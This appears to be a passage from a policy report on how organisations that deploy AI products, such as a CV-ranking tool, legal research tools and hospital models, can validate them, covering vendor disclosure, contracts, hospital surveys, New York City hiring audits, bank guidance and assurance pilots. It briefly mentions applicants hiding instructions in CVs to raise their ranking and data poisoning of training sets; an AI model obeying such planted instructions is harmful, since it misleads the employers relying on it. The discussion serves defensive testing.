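One score per question may still not be enough. A model can answer the same question differently on each run, so some of the questions that appear to have declined most will have just had unlucky runs. Reynolds's remedy is to run each question several times, then use half the runs to identify the questions that declined most and the other half to measure how far they fell. A deployer can do this only if the developer has kept the repeated answers. Deployers also benefit from knowing why an answer failed, because a "fail" could mean that the model lacked the ability, the instructions conflicted, or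 the grader was inconsistent.

### What model developers publish

The broadest evidence on disclosure comes from an annual index that began in 2023. The latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), scored 13 model developers on 100 yes-or-no indicators. These cover the resources used to build each company's flagship model, the model itself, and its use after release. Seven companies wrote their own reports, and the researchers compiled the other six from public documents. Two researchers scored each indicator independently and agreed 89.4% of the time. The companies could then challenge their scores, and this process raised scores by almost ten points on average.

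The final average score was about 41 out of 100, down from 58 in 2024. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. The average fell partly because the test was harder. More than half of the indicators were new, and the team set stricter standards for several others, according to the project's website, Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). But some companies also stopped publishing information they had published before.

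The total is a poor guide for a deployer, because a point for disclosing water use counts as much as a point for explaining how model versions work. The indicators closest to validation give a more useful picture:

| What the company disclosed | Companies, out of 13 |
|---|---|
| A log of changes to the model | 13 |
| Results of capability tests | 12 |
| A protocol for versions and their retirement | 7 at most |
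| Results of risk tests, published at release | 4 |
| How well the model's safeguards work | 3 |
| Code and prompts for repeating the capability tests | 2 |
| Code and prompts for repeating the risk tests | 1 |
| Overlap between the training data and the test questions | 0 |

A customer who has a change log but no versioning protocol can learn that the model has changed, but not how long the old version will remain available. Amazon's disclosure on this point got worse. In 2024 it said it would notify customers of new versions of its Titan models and give them time to switch. In 2025 it said it did not publicly disclose a versioning protocol for its Nova models, although its Bedrock service labels each model with its life-cycle stage.

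Nearly every company publishes capability results, since good results help sell the model. But only AI21 Labs and IBM released the code and prompts that would let a builder rerun the tests after changing the model. No company adequately disclosed how far its test questions overlapped with its training data, so customers also cannot tell how much of a high score comes from memorization.

The index is limited evidence of deployers' access. It measures what companies tell the public, and a large customer may get more under a private contract. It does not cover application builders such as the CV-software company. The models it scored, including Claude 4 and OpenAI's o3, are no longer current. Companies that wrote their own reports scored about twice as high as those whose reports the researchers compiled, so the scores partly reflect willingness to take part.

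Still, companies vary in how much they disclose, which suggests that much of the secrecy is a choice. On average, developers that sell mainly to businesses scored more than twice as high as those that serve both businesses and consumers. Wan and colleagues suggest that business customers want more information because they take on some of the model's risks. But commercial pressure alone does not guarantee disclosure, since Amazon, which the researchers class as business-focused, scored only 39.

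Developers also get little information from deployers. IBM and Writer, two of the most open companies, said they lacked information about how much customers use their models and for what.

Results were somewhat better under EU criteria. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark of language models for the German public sector, scored 39 models from 13 providers on 21 questions about documentation under the AI Act. The average was 26.9 out of 42, or 64%. Scores ranged from 18 to 38, with the highest going to Apertus 70B, which its Swiss developers designed with the Act in mind. Builders may receive documents that a developer does not publish, so the scores could understate what some builders have.

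The ten highest-scoring models all have downloadable weights. Builders who download them can keep the same version for as long as they like, which no document can ensure. The employer would still need the CV-software company to keep its prompt and other software fixed. Open weights also don't guarantee good documentation. Alibaba, DeepSeek and Meta all published their models' weights but scored below average in the 2025 index.

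### Testing the legal research tools

Even less information may be available about finished products, such as the legal research tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters. LexisNexis advertised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations". In early 2024, a Thomson Reuters executive said that drawing on a legal database reduced hallucinations "to nearly zero".

Magesh, Surani and colleagues tested these claims in *Hallucination-Free?* (2024). They counted an answer as a hallucination if it contained false information or wrongly asserted that a source supported a statement. This standard is stricter than checking that a cited case exists, so a product could fail even if every citation had a working link.

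The Stanford-led team registered its 202 questions before testing, which prevented it from choosing questions according to the results. Eighty were general legal research questions and 70 concerned particular jurisdictions or recent changes in the law. Another 30 asked for facts about cases, and 22 contained a false premise. The researchers marked the answers by hand. When another marker independently checked 48 of them, the two sets of marks agreed in 85% of cases. The journal version, *Hallucination-Free* (Magesh, 2025), gives these results:

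| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research (Thomson Reuters) | 41% | 25% | About 33% |
| Ask Practical Law AI (Thomson Reuters) | 19% | 62% | More than 17% |

All three tools hallucinated less than GPT-4 did without a legal database, so the search component helped. But some errors were basic, such as the Westlaw tool's claim that the Nebraska Supreme Court had reversed the US Supreme Court on a question of federal law, which is impossible. Other errors were harder to spot, because a reader had to study the cited case to discover that it held the opposite of what the tool claimed.

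These figures describe products from March to May 2024, so they do not show the error rates of the versions on sale now. They also cannot be used to estimate how often a typical firm would have seen errors at the time, because the researchers chose some questions to probe known weaknesses. However, the tools did best on the false-premise questions and worse on those closest to lawyers' ordinary work.

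According to LawNext's *Stanford Will Augment Its Study Finding That AI Legal Research Tools Hallucinate* (2024), Thomson Reuters did not grant the researchers' three requests to test its main product, the Westlaw tool. They instead tested Ask Practical Law AI, which draws only on guides and articles about legal practice. Critics had a point when they said it was unfair to compare this limited product with LexisNexis's general research tool, but Thomson Reuters had caused the problem by refusing access to the Westlaw tool.

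Thomson Reuters had withheld the Westlaw tool from the researchers but let them test it soon after their first report appeared. LawNext's *In Redo of Its Study, Stanford Finds Westlaw's AI Hallucinates at Double* (2024) reports that the tool hallucinated almost twice as often as its competitor. A law firm with a subscription could have tried the product without special permission, but it would have lacked the publicity that apparently persuaded the company to allow outside testing.

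Access to the product was also poorly suited to testing. The researchers could send questions to GPT-4 automatically, but had to paste each one into the legal tools' chat windows. A firm that followed Reynolds's design would have to do this 800 times, and an ordinary chat window would not let it add the irrelevant cases to the search results. The vendors published few details about their models, so a firm might not know whether the product had changed during the test.

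### What the contracts say

Coding tools provide the clearest recent evidence on how contracts divide the work of checking. *Where Accountability Lives* (Farrag and Saber, 2026) studied four coding agents, which can write and submit software changes with little supervision. It compared the products' documentation with 18 policy documents from seven providers.

Cursor's terms make the user responsible for evaluating the use of any suggestion. But according to Cursor's documentation, the product can do this evaluation itself and record the result as an approval. A customer could therefore have an approval on file even though no person had done the evaluation.

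Farrag and Saber also discuss an earlier study in which Treude examined the terms for nine coding tools. Providers generally gave customers the rights to the output and made them responsible for whether it was correct and lawful, however much of the work the tool had done on its own.

This arrangement is defensible because the customer decides how to use the output and can see the consequences, while the provider may know nothing about either. Software customers can also run the code to see whether it works. An employer can't check a CV ranking in an equivalent way, so a similar clause in its contract would demand more of the employer. If the seller makes the employer responsible for checking the product, it should also supply the fixed version and configuration details needed for the check.

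Logs may not show whether anyone did the checking. In the documents that Farrag and Saber collected, no record established that a user had carried out the evaluation required by the terms. GitHub's audit log, for example, records that someone submitted a review but not whether they approved the change. In the hiring case, a log might show that a recruiter opened a ranking and chose six people, but not whether the recruiter read any of the other CVs, so the employer would have to record that itself.

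These findings come from published documents about one kind of product, not from observing customers. Claims that such documents omit something are also easy to get wrong. Other readers rechecked eight of these claims and refuted five, and Farrag and Saber revised the study.

Contracts can also restrict testing. Software licences sometimes forbid customers to publish benchmark results or probe a product's security. Magesh and colleagues describe the conditions of use for legal AI tools as far more restrictive than those for AI systems in other fields. If the CV product's licence banned publication, the employer could still validate it privately, but every other customer would have to find the same faults alone. A ban on security testing would be worse, because the employer could not check whether applicants can raise their ranking by hiding instructions in a CV without breaching the licence.

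The employer should therefore settle these points before it buys. It could ask for written permission to run automated tests, try hidden instructions on a separate copy of the product, and publish error rates after giving the seller time to respond. It could also ask the seller to keep the tested version available for a stated period, though a small employer may have little power to insist.

### Reasons for secrecy, and controlled access

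Developers have reasons to withhold information, some better than others. Anthropic said for 27 of the index's 100 indicators that the information was proprietary and that keeping it private protected its competitive advantages and intellectual property. Google was more specific. It said that details of its training data could help someone plant harmful material in that data, and that competitors or attackers could combine figures on computing power with other details to work out how it builds its models.

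These concerns are plausible, but they apply mainly to training data, computing power and model design. An employer can validate a CV product without knowing any of these. The concerns do not explain why a company would refuse to say when a model has changed or how long a version will last.

Security and disclosure are also compatible in some cases. Eight of the 13 companies, including Anthropic and Google, described how they protect their model weights from theft. Wan and colleagues think this level of disclosure weakens security little, if at all.

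Companies may also fear lawsuits. Wan and colleagues suggest that publishing the results of risk tests could increase a developer's liability, and that copyright cases discourage openness about training data. Withholding this information may be legally sensible for the developer, but it leaves customers to take on risks that the developer knows more about.

The best argument for withholding test material is that later models may memorise the answers to published questions. This justifies keeping the questions secret, but not the results. A developer could release the topic, score and type of error for each question without releasing its text. Reynolds also suggests replacing the held-out questions regularly.

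Reynolds accepts that raw test data may be too sensitive, valuable or large to publish. A developer could instead control who sees the data, provide a secure place to examine it, let an independent auditor check it, or release a less sensitive version with enough detail. The arrangement must let someone check the particular claim that the deployer wants to make. For the hiring product, the employer's analyst might sign a confidentiality agreement and look up the results for CVs with career breaks. For tests about weapons, even the topics of the failed questions might be too dangerous to share with an ordinary customer.

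Controlled access addresses most worries about trade secrets, but it lets the supplier decide who gets in. A company can refuse a critical tester, as Thomson Reuters at first did, or allow the test and forbid publication. Little is publicly known about how often developers grant such access. In the 2025 index, five companies disclosed that they gave outside researchers credits to use their models. Only Amazon and IBM disclosed whether they offered specialised access and roughly how many users had it.

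The employer also needs a stable product to test, which seeing the developer's results would not provide. A promise to keep a version available and announce changes would help the employer's validation more, and the supplier could make that promise without revealing how the model works. However, running old models takes computing power, and old versions may have security flaws that newer ones fix. A fixed period of support, with exceptions for urgent repairs, would be a reasonable compromise, provided the employer learned of each repair in time to test again.

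## Do deployers have the staff, data and money to validate?

Even if the employer in the hiring example gets everything it wants from its supplier, including a fixed version and permission to test, it still needs people who can design a test, enough past cases with known answers, and money for the work. Large organisations usually have all three, though many still leave some of the testing undone. Small ones often lack at least one. The best evidence comes from US hospitals, because they report what they check in a national survey.

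### What US hospitals say they check

Paige Nong and colleagues analysed the American Hospital Association's 2023 survey of hospitals' computer systems in a study published in *Health Affairs* in January 2025. About 65% of hospitals used predictive models, such as those that estimate a patient's risk of sepsis. Of these 1,696 hospitals, 61% had tested models for accuracy on their own data, according to MedTech Dive, and only 44% had tested for bias, according to Healthcare Dive.

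Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues (2025), in *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024*, added the next year's survey, in which 1,587 hospitals used such models. Their federal data brief gives the share of users that had evaluated most or all of their models on local data:

| Hospitals using predictive AI | Accuracy, 2023 | Accuracy, 2024 | Bias, 2023 | Bias, 2024 |
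|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 63% | 71% | 44% | 57% |
| Part of a multi-hospital system | 66% | 76% | 46% | 62% |
| Independent | 44% | 41% | 30% | 31% |
| 400 beds or more | 65% | 74% | 45% | 61% |
| Fewer than 100 beds | 61% | 65% | 41% | 52% |
| For-profit | 85% | 83% | 85% | 83% |
| Government-owned | 55% | 53% | 35% | 43% |

Local testing became more common overall, but it barely increased at independent hospitals. In 2024, the gap in accuracy testing rates was 35 percentage points between independent hospitals and those in a hospital system, compared with nine points between the largest and smallest hospitals. A small hospital can apparently test AI tools locally if it belongs to a system with a central team.

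Part of that gap may have a less encouraging explanation. The survey asked about evaluation with data from "your hospital or health system", so a hospital could answer yes because its parent company had tested the model on patients elsewhere. As the second Epic sepsis model showed, a threshold that suits one hospital can miss many cases at another. In each year, for-profit hospitals also had the same figure for accuracy as for bias, perhaps because a few large chains gave the same answers for all their hospitals.

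The survey also did not measure the quality of the tests, so a hospital that checked 50 patient records could give the same answer as one that checked 50,000. About half of the hospitals did not respond in 2024. Among respondents that used models, 15% did not know whether anyone had evaluated the models for accuracy, and 21% did not know whether anyone had evaluated them for bias.

Neither year's table divides hospitals by wealth, but Nong's team looked at operating margins. Fierce Healthcare's *Not enough hospitals are testing their predictive AI models for accuracy, bias* reports that hospitals with higher margins tested more often, and that hospitals that built their own models tested more often than those that used models from their record system's supplier. A sound division of duties between developers and deployers would have hospitals test more when they buy models, since those are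 the models they know least about.

Lack of money cannot be the only reason hospitals skip testing. In 2024, 39% of hospitals with at least 400 beds that used models did not report testing most of them for bias, though hospitals of that size usually employ people who could do it. The Association of Health Care Journalists' *Hospitals don’t always test AI for accuracy and bias, study says* lists several possible reasons suggested by Nong's team. Hospitals may be unable to test because of cost or a lack of technical skill, but they may also underestimate the harm, see no financial reward for testing, or believe that nobody requires it.

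*A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment*, an October 2026 review, cites research finding that most hospitals lack the infrastructure and trained staff to govern AI properly, and that staff turnover makes this worse. If that is right, and 71% of users still evaluate most of their models for accuracy, many of those evaluations are probably quite limited.

### Generative tools have spread faster than the evidence

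All these evaluation rates are for predictive models. *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals* (Everson, Nong and Richwine, 2025) uses the 2024 survey, which provides only an indirect measure of how carefully hospitals adopt generative tools. Of 2,174 hospitals, 31.5% had a language model built into their record system. The paper compares this adoption with local checks of predictive models for accuracy and bias, and with monitoring after launch.

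Among hospitals that used predictive models, 32.6% did none of the three checks for most or all of their models, and 28.2% of that group already used generative AI. So about 9% of hospitals with predictive models used generative AI without routinely testing their predictive models.

Of the hospitals that did all three checks, 40.2% already used generative AI and another 40.2% planned to within a year. Early use was most common among hospitals that did just one check, at 61.1%. The most thorough hospitals may have been waiting until they knew how to test the new tools, though the survey had no question about this.

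*Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026) found that 77% of 2,203 hospitals used generative AI in 2025, while 69% used predictive AI. The most common use of generative AI, at 73% of hospitals, was writing clinical notes from recordings of consultations. The study does not report how many hospitals evaluated these tools.

The spread of generative AI among critical access hospitals, which are very small and mostly remote, is a particular concern because these hospitals have a weaker record of testing predictive models. In 2024, only 59% of those with predictive models had tested most of them for accuracy, compared with 74% of other hospitals. After allowing for other differences, Richwine and colleagues found that critical access hospitals were about eight percentage points less likely than other hospitals to use predictive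 AI, but found no statistically significant gap in the use of generative AI.

These tools can also be harder to test. A hospital can compare a sepsis score with its own records of who developed sepsis, but to check a note that an AI system wrote from a recorded consultation, someone has to listen to the recording and look for errors and omissions.

### What practitioners find difficult

*Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (NIST AI 800-4; Rao, Keller and colleagues, March 2026) gives a wider view of the obstacles. It draws mainly on 87 papers and three workshops that NIST ran in April and May 2025. About 200 outside experts attended, along with specialists from more than ten federal agencies.

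Participants complained about the cost of monitoring, especially for AI agents that work on long tasks and for any system that needs people to check its output. They also had trouble hiring experts and training existing staff. One participant warned that an organisation without enough experts may have blind spots and become overconfident, because nobody there knows what it has failed to check.

Another barrier is a lack of ground truth, meaning reliable answers to compare the output with. One paper in the NIST review describes ground truth in live use as "often delayed, costly, or entirely unavailable". All three apply in hiring, where the employer may need a year to learn whether a recruit is any good, has to pay experienced recruiters to judge old applications, and never finds out how most rejected applicants would have performed.

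Suppliers add to the work by changing their products quickly. Participants said they struggled to make sure they could monitor each new feature before their staff began using it. Internal procedures can also be slow, so a product may change before a study of it is approved. One participant said approval took months even for studies that were exempt from the rules on research with human subjects.

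Some organisations do not know which tools to monitor because employees use AI services through personal accounts. Asking users to report problems is an imperfect substitute for testing. One participant expected people to ignore pop-up surveys unless they were unhappy, which would make the responses a poor estimate of how often the system fails.

Rao and colleagues also recorded problems of motivation. Competition encourages companies to launch quickly, and a supplier has little reason to build monitoring features unless customers will pay for them. Several participants did not know what to measure because they had no trusted standard to follow. An organisation in that position might be willing and able to pay for testing but still spend the money badly.

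The workshops show the range of difficulties but not how common each one is. Participants included model developers and computing companies as well as deployers, and one person's complaint could appear beside one that everybody shared.

### What might a local test cost?

None of the hospital studies, nor the NIST report, states how much money or staff time one local validation takes. Lawmakers cannot judge whether a testing duty is reasonable for small deployers without some idea of these amounts. The two constructed examples used earlier allow a rough estimate based on assumed working times.

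If two recruiters at the employer with 600 old applications each spent five minutes judging every application, this would take 100 hours in total, or about two and a half weeks of one person's time. Someone would also have to run the product and analyse the results. Many employers could manage this work, and they could reuse the judgements when the product changed.

The law firm in Reynolds's example would need far more time:

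| Task | Assumed time | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Two lawyers list the decisions that each of 400 memos must cite | 30 minutes per lawyer per request | 400 hours |
| Lawyers review 800 drafts, two for each request | 15 minutes per draft | 200 hours |
| Scorers count defects in each memo before and after review | 10 minutes per score | About 267 hours |

The total is about 867 hours, roughly a tenth of a five-lawyer firm's yearly working time. The firm might reasonably test one type of memo instead of two, or go without the tool.

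For the employer, data are a greater constraint than labour, because no budget can add to the 60 good applicants in its records.

A large health system has more resources for validation. *Developing and Applying the BE-FAIR Equity Framework* describes how the University of California, Davis, whose health system has two hospitals, 2,200 physicians and 160,000 patients, checked one of its own models for bias. The model predicted who would need unplanned hospital care in the following 12 months. The BE-FAIR team used a year of patient data and another year of outcomes to compare predicted with actual visits for different groups. UC Davis already had these records. A clinic that began collecting them when it bought a model would have to wait two years, and would have far fewer patients in each group.

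### New York City's hiring audits

Hospitals mostly decide for themselves how much to test, but since July 2023 New York City's Local Law 144 has required employers to have certain hiring tools tested. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), an employer must have an independent auditor check the tool for bias every year, publish a summary of the results on its website, and tell candidates that it uses the tool.

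The auditor calculates how often the tool selects people of each sex, race and ethnicity, then divides each group's rate by the highest group's rate to get its impact ratio. If the CV product selected 40% of men and 30% of women, the ratio for women would be 0.75. Under a rule of thumb in US discrimination law, a ratio below 0.8 is a reason to investigate, but Local Law 144 sets no minimum.

Like the annual review in Colorado's 2024 act, the audit looks for discrimination and does not ask whether the tool selects the right people.

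Few employers seemed to comply at first. For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 students acted as job seekers and searched the websites of 391 employers about five months after the law took effect. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices about the tools. That does not mean the other employers broke the law, since outsiders cannot tell which of them use a tool that the law covers. The study calls this uncertainty "null compliance" and gives seven possible explanations for a missing report or notice:

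| Possible explanation | Type of reason |
|---|---|
| The employer does not use such a tool | Nothing to audit |
| It does not know about the law | Inability |
| It is still looking for or waiting on an auditor | Inability |
| It has decided that the law does not cover its tool | Legal discretion |
| It has an audit but keeps it private to limit legal risk | Unwillingness |
| It notifies candidates by email or post | Compliance that outsiders cannot see |
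| It has posted the documents where they are hard to find | Poor compliance |

Employers have this legal discretion because of how the city defines a covered tool. The law applies if an employer relies only on the tool's output, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a person's. Two employers could buy the same CV-ranking product, and only the one that gives the ranking more weight than any other factor would need an audit. An employer could avoid the duty by telling its recruiters to treat the ranking as one factor among several, even if the recruiters kept interviewing the top-ranked candidates.

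An employer with a bad audit result also has a good reason not to publish it. According to *Null Compliance*, the fines could in theory reach about $547,500 a year, but a discrimination case could cost much more, and a published audit might help someone bring one. Nearly all the audits the students found had impact ratios above 0.8. The tools may have been fair, or employers with worse results may not have published them.

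Some employers would struggle to get a proper audit even if they wanted one. Most lease their tools, and usually neither they nor their auditors can see the supplier's training data or how the product works inside. The law places duties on the employer but none on the supplier.

### When the regulator does not check

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law mainly in response to complaints. In a review published in December 2025, the New York State Comptroller called the department's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 "ineffective". City staff had found one problem in 32 published audits, while the Comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential problems in the same documents. To test how complaints were handled, the auditors also called the city's helpline about hiring tools, and 75% of their calls never reached the department.

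According to DLA Piper's account of the review, the department's staff could have followed a formal enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office, but did neither. The failure was therefore partly organisational, and more money alone would not necessarily have corrected it.

The department has since agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations, including interviews and demonstrations of tools where appropriate. Investigators could use these to learn how much weight recruiters give a ranking, which they can't learn from a website. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that the department also has a larger budget, more staff and a new research and analytics division. The law firm advises employers to list their automated hiring tools now. Employers that were unwilling to comply face a greater risk of enforcement than before, but those outside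 the law's definition still have no duty to test.

Public bodies that deploy AI have similar weaknesses. BABL AI's *DiNapoli Audit Warns of Gaps in AI Oversight* reports that the Comptroller's 2025 audit of four New York State agencies found limited training and no inventory of AI tools, even though one agency used AI to monitor prisoners. City & State (2026) noted in August that New York City still relies on its agencies to report their own tools.

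### Banks and the models they buy

Banks have much longer experience of checking other companies' models. In April 2011 the Federal Reserve and another bank regulator, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, issued guidance on model risk, known as SR 11-7. Model risk is the danger that a bank loses money because a model is wrong or because staff misuse it. The guidance covered models a bank bought as well as those it built. Validation had three parts: checking that the model's design made sense, comparing its predictions with what happened, and monitoring it in use.

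On 17 April 2026 the two agencies and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced it. The new text, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), keeps the three parts of validation. It says the same principles apply even if a supplier withholds its code, data or methods. The bank, or an outside party, should try to understand the model's design, development data and performance, then keep checking whether the model's results are accurate and suit the bank's purpose.

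A bank can usefully test a credit model whose workings are secret by comparing its predictions with which borrowers repaid their loans. This comparison is close to domain validation. The bank should normally validate the model before first use. If it needs the model urgently, it can start earlier but should consider limiting the model's use or monitoring it more closely.

The guidance also recommends that the checking include "effective challenge" by experts who are independent enough to be objective and senior enough to get a model changed. An employer might have an analyst with the skill to find a fault in the CV product but without the authority to make the head of recruitment stop using it.

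Regulators have loosened the expectations in some respects. The 2026 text says it is most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets and that a bank will not face criticism merely for departing from it. Supervisors can still act if poor model management leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law. Management Solutions' *Revised Guide on Model Risk Management* also finds the new text more flexible about organisational independence, though stronger on supplier oversight.

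The new guidance also excludes generative AI and AI agents, described in a footnote as "novel and rapidly evolving". A bank that buys a conventional credit-scoring model should validate it under the guidance, but the guidance doesn't cover a CV-ranking product built on a foundation model. According to the footnote, the bank should still use its general risk management to determine suitable controls for such tools. In April the agencies planned to ask for information about AI models, including generative ones, according to KPMG (2026).

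Regulators understandably did not want to apply methods for numerical models to systems that write text. But excluding these systems leaves even the deployers most experienced in validation without specific guidance on the tools now spreading fastest.

Banks are also unusually well placed to validate models. They employ statisticians, lose their own money when a credit model fails, and have supervisors who visit them. They learn which loans went bad, although, like employers, they learn little about the people they turned away. The guidance sets out what regulators expect but doesn't show how well banks do it. Its main lesson for other deployers is that a large organisation with the right staff can meet a duty to validate the products it buys.

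### Making validation cheaper

AI might reduce the work validation requires of smaller deployers. An AI agent can write the code to run 600 applications through a product, count the errors and calculate the confidence bounds, so an employer may not need a statistician for the routine parts. Participants in NIST's workshops worried about whether human review could keep pace with a system's growing use, and AI systems can mark output faster than people can.

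However, an AI grader cannot determine which applicants this employer's recruiters would have wanted to interview. If it runs on the same foundation model as the CV product, it may also penalise career breaks as the product does. Automatic graders can also misclassify results, like the one that counted refusals as successful attacks. A sensible compromise is for people to mark a random sample and measure how often the grader's marks match theirs before it marks the rest.

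Shared test sets would be another way to spread the cost. Many employers could use one collection of CVs with agreed answers, and a product that did badly on it would not be worth testing further. But a good result would not show whether the product works for a particular employer. *Moving beyond the benchmarks* argues that a general-purpose model does not justify a general-purpose evaluation, because patients, data and what counts as a benefit differ between clinical settings. A shared test would probably omit details such as the Kenyan clinics' use of "FGC".

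Deployers could more safely share the validation method. A trade body could supply the scoring rules, the software and a table of sample sizes, and each employer would add its own cases and recruiters. This would help with the lack of standards that practitioners described to NIST, but it would not provide more cases for an employer with only 60 suitable past applicants.

The remaining option is to test less where an error would do little harm. Under the Federal Reserve guidance, a bank judges a model's importance by its purpose and how heavily the business relies on it. For an unimportant model, the bank may only need to record that it exists, monitor it, and watch for changes that would make it important. An employer could do the same with a chatbot that drafts job advertisements and focus its testing on the product that ranks applicants.

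NIST's *New Report*, a summary of NIST AI 800-4, lists whether monitoring should depend on risk among its open questions. Basing monitoring on risk seems right, and it is better than exempting deployers by number of staff, as Colorado's 2024 act did. But it is hard to decide what counts as low risk. Richwine and colleagues suggest that note-writing tools spread quickly partly because hospitals saw them as lower-risk, yet a note that leaves out a drug allergy could lead another doctor to prescribe that drug.

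A deployer that classifies its own tools also has the discretion that made New York's law so hard to enforce. Banks commonly keep an inventory of their models, and requiring one from other deployers could help. Each deployer would list its AI tools, say what happens when each one is wrong, and explain why it chose a light or a full test. A small employer could do that in an afternoon, and a regulator could then examine the decision even without an audit.

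## Outside testers and shared laboratories

An employer without the staff or data to validate the CV product could hire an independent tester, use a laboratory that serves its whole sector, rely on a regulator's test facility, or have the CV-software company run tests at the employer's site.

| Arrangement | Who pays | Who supplies the data | Who sees the results | What the deployer still has to do |
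|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent tester | The deployer or the builder | The deployer, plus cases the tester invents | The client | Decide which errors matter, provide experts, retest after changes |
| Sector laboratory | The builder | A few large institutions | The builder, which decides whether to publish | Test with its own cases and staff |
| Regulator's facility | Builders, through pooled fees, and taxpayers | Public registers and research networks | Everyone | Try the product in its own workflow and monitor it |
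| Builder at the customer's site | Either company, depending on the contract | The deployer | Both companies | Set the pass mark, hold back the answers, check the marking |

The laboratory row describes a service for US health AI that opened in 2025, and the regulator row describes a Nordic proposal from 2026. The terms in the other two rows depend on the contract.

### Singapore's pilot

Singapore's Global AI Assurance Pilot, which began in February 2025, matched deployers with independent testers. According to the AI Verify Foundation's *Assurance Pilot Main Report* (2025), 17 organisations with generative AI applications and 16 specialist testing firms took part. The foundation, a non-profit owned by a government agency, arranged some of the matches. Most organisations worked with one firm, and two worked with two. Sixteen of the applications were in use, although seven of those were beta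 versions or had only a limited group of users.

The organisers wanted tests of the whole application, run by a company that had neither built nor deployed it. Participants worried most about inaccurate or incomplete output, then about unsafe content and breaches of industry rules. Testers rarely used ready-made benchmarks except to check for unsafe content. They mostly wrote new cases for each application, simulated unusual users or attacked the product. In most of the tests, a language model scored at least some of the output, and people usually checked the scores.

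Five of the 17 "deployers" were application builders that planned to sell to other businesses. One of them, MIND Interview, makes a tool for screening job candidates. Its tester calculated impact ratios by sex, by race and by the two combined, much as New York City's auditors do. That test could benefit every employer that bought the tool, but it would not show how any one employer's recruiters used the scores.

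The work at Changi General Hospital shows what a specialist tester can add. The hospital's application summarises medical reports and recommends follow-up for each patient. Besides the obvious test of comparing the final output with a medical expert's answer, the testing firm, Softserve, checked whether the model had extracted the right facts from the reports. It then put those facts through the fixed decision tree in the medical guideline to see which recommendation should follow. These extra checks let the hospital tell whether a bad recommendation came from misreading the report or misapplying the guideline.

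The organisers did not ask for the test results, so nobody can use the pilot to estimate how often such applications fail. They did record what made the testing difficult:

| Difficulty | Applications affected, out of 17 |
|---|---|
| Finding or generating suitable test data | 13 |
| Slow or limited access to the application | 5 |
| Confidentiality, privacy and security limits | 5 |
| No detailed record of the steps inside the application | 4 |
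| Getting enough of the experts' time | 4 |
| Different answers to the same input | 3 |

Many of the tests took the deployer and tester a combined 50 to 100 hours over two to four weeks, though a few took hundreds of hours. Many organisations can spare 50 to 100 hours, but that was usually enough for only a few hundred test cases. Finding no failures in 300 cases would show only that the failure rate was below about 1%.

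Hiring an outside tester therefore helps more with a lack of skill than with a lack of data. The employer in the hiring example would still have only 60 good applicants to test on.

### The sandbox that followed

The foundation continued the scheme as the Global AI Assurance Sandbox, which opened on 7 July 2025, according to the OECD's *Global AI Assurance Sandbox* (2026). The AI Verify Foundation's *Recap of AI Assurance Exchange, ISE and ATxSummit 2026* (2026) reports a total of 30 applications from 14 sectors by May 2026. That total seems to include the pilot's 17, since the latest group had 13 case studies.

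In the two new cases that involve hiring, one firm tested an AI agent that helps companies recruit, and another tested how the job site Jobstreet matches people with vacancies. Changi General Hospital returned with a different product, a chatbot that answers junior doctors' questions about clinical guidelines. These are useful examples for other deployers, but a scheme that tests 13 applications in about ten months can cover only a tiny share of the products in use.

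### The plan for US health laboratories

A shared laboratory could test a product once on behalf of many deployers. The Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), a US non-profit whose members include hospitals and technology companies, wanted to build a network of these laboratories. Its leaders proposed the network in *A Nationwide Network of Health AI Assurance Laboratories* (2024), arguing that medical AI had plenty of work on standards but no national system for applying them. CHAI planned about 30 laboratories and a public registry of report cards, according to Healthcare Innovation's *CHAI Envisions Federated Network of 30 Assurance Labs*.

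The laboratories soon drew opposition. Reader (2024) reported in March that startups and their investors, who had not been included in the planning, were worried about them. CHAI's members included Google, Microsoft and the Mayo Clinic, all of which had their own AI interests. That December, four Republican members of Congress objected to fee-charging laboratories made up of competing companies and warned that the plan could duplicate the work of regulators (Fox, *Republicans want changes from HHS on AI assurance labs*).

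The worry about competition was reasonable. The Mayo Clinic already had a laboratory that tested both commercial algorithms and its own. Even if such a laboratory acted fairly, a startup would have to show its product to a possible rival and wait for the rival's verdict.

The worry that the laboratories would duplicate the Food and Drug Administration's work was weaker, because the agency reviews medical devices but does not check how each hospital uses them. The Biden administration had also supported the laboratories partly because the agency lacked staff.

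Fierce Healthcare's *CHAI collaborators open shop to validate algorithms, marking pivot point for health* describes the first testing service that CHAI certified, in May 2025. Two medical schools, Icahn at Mount Sinai in New York and Morehouse in Atlanta, supplied patient data. The company BeeKeeperAI ran developers' heart-failure models on the data in a secure environment, so the developers never received the records and the schools never received the models. A simple validation might take a week or two. The developer paid and could decide whether to publish the results. The service did not offer hospitals local validation.

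No models were being tested or waiting to be tested when the service opened. BeeKeeperAI's chief executive, Michael Blum, said many startups were not ready, and that for those already selling a product, another validation "could create waves". Such a test would do little for a developer with a good product to sell and could badly hurt one with a bad product.

The wider network never opened. CHAI's chief executive, Brian Anderson, said the idea collapsed in early 2025, according to Fierce Healthcare's *CHAI's AI oversight ambitions falter with scrapped AI labs*. He had learned that one of the country's best-resourced hospitals was spending millions of dollars a year to oversee a handful of models. Hospitals were more interested in help monitoring tools they had already bought than in tests before purchase. CHAI began recommending companies that sell monitoring services.

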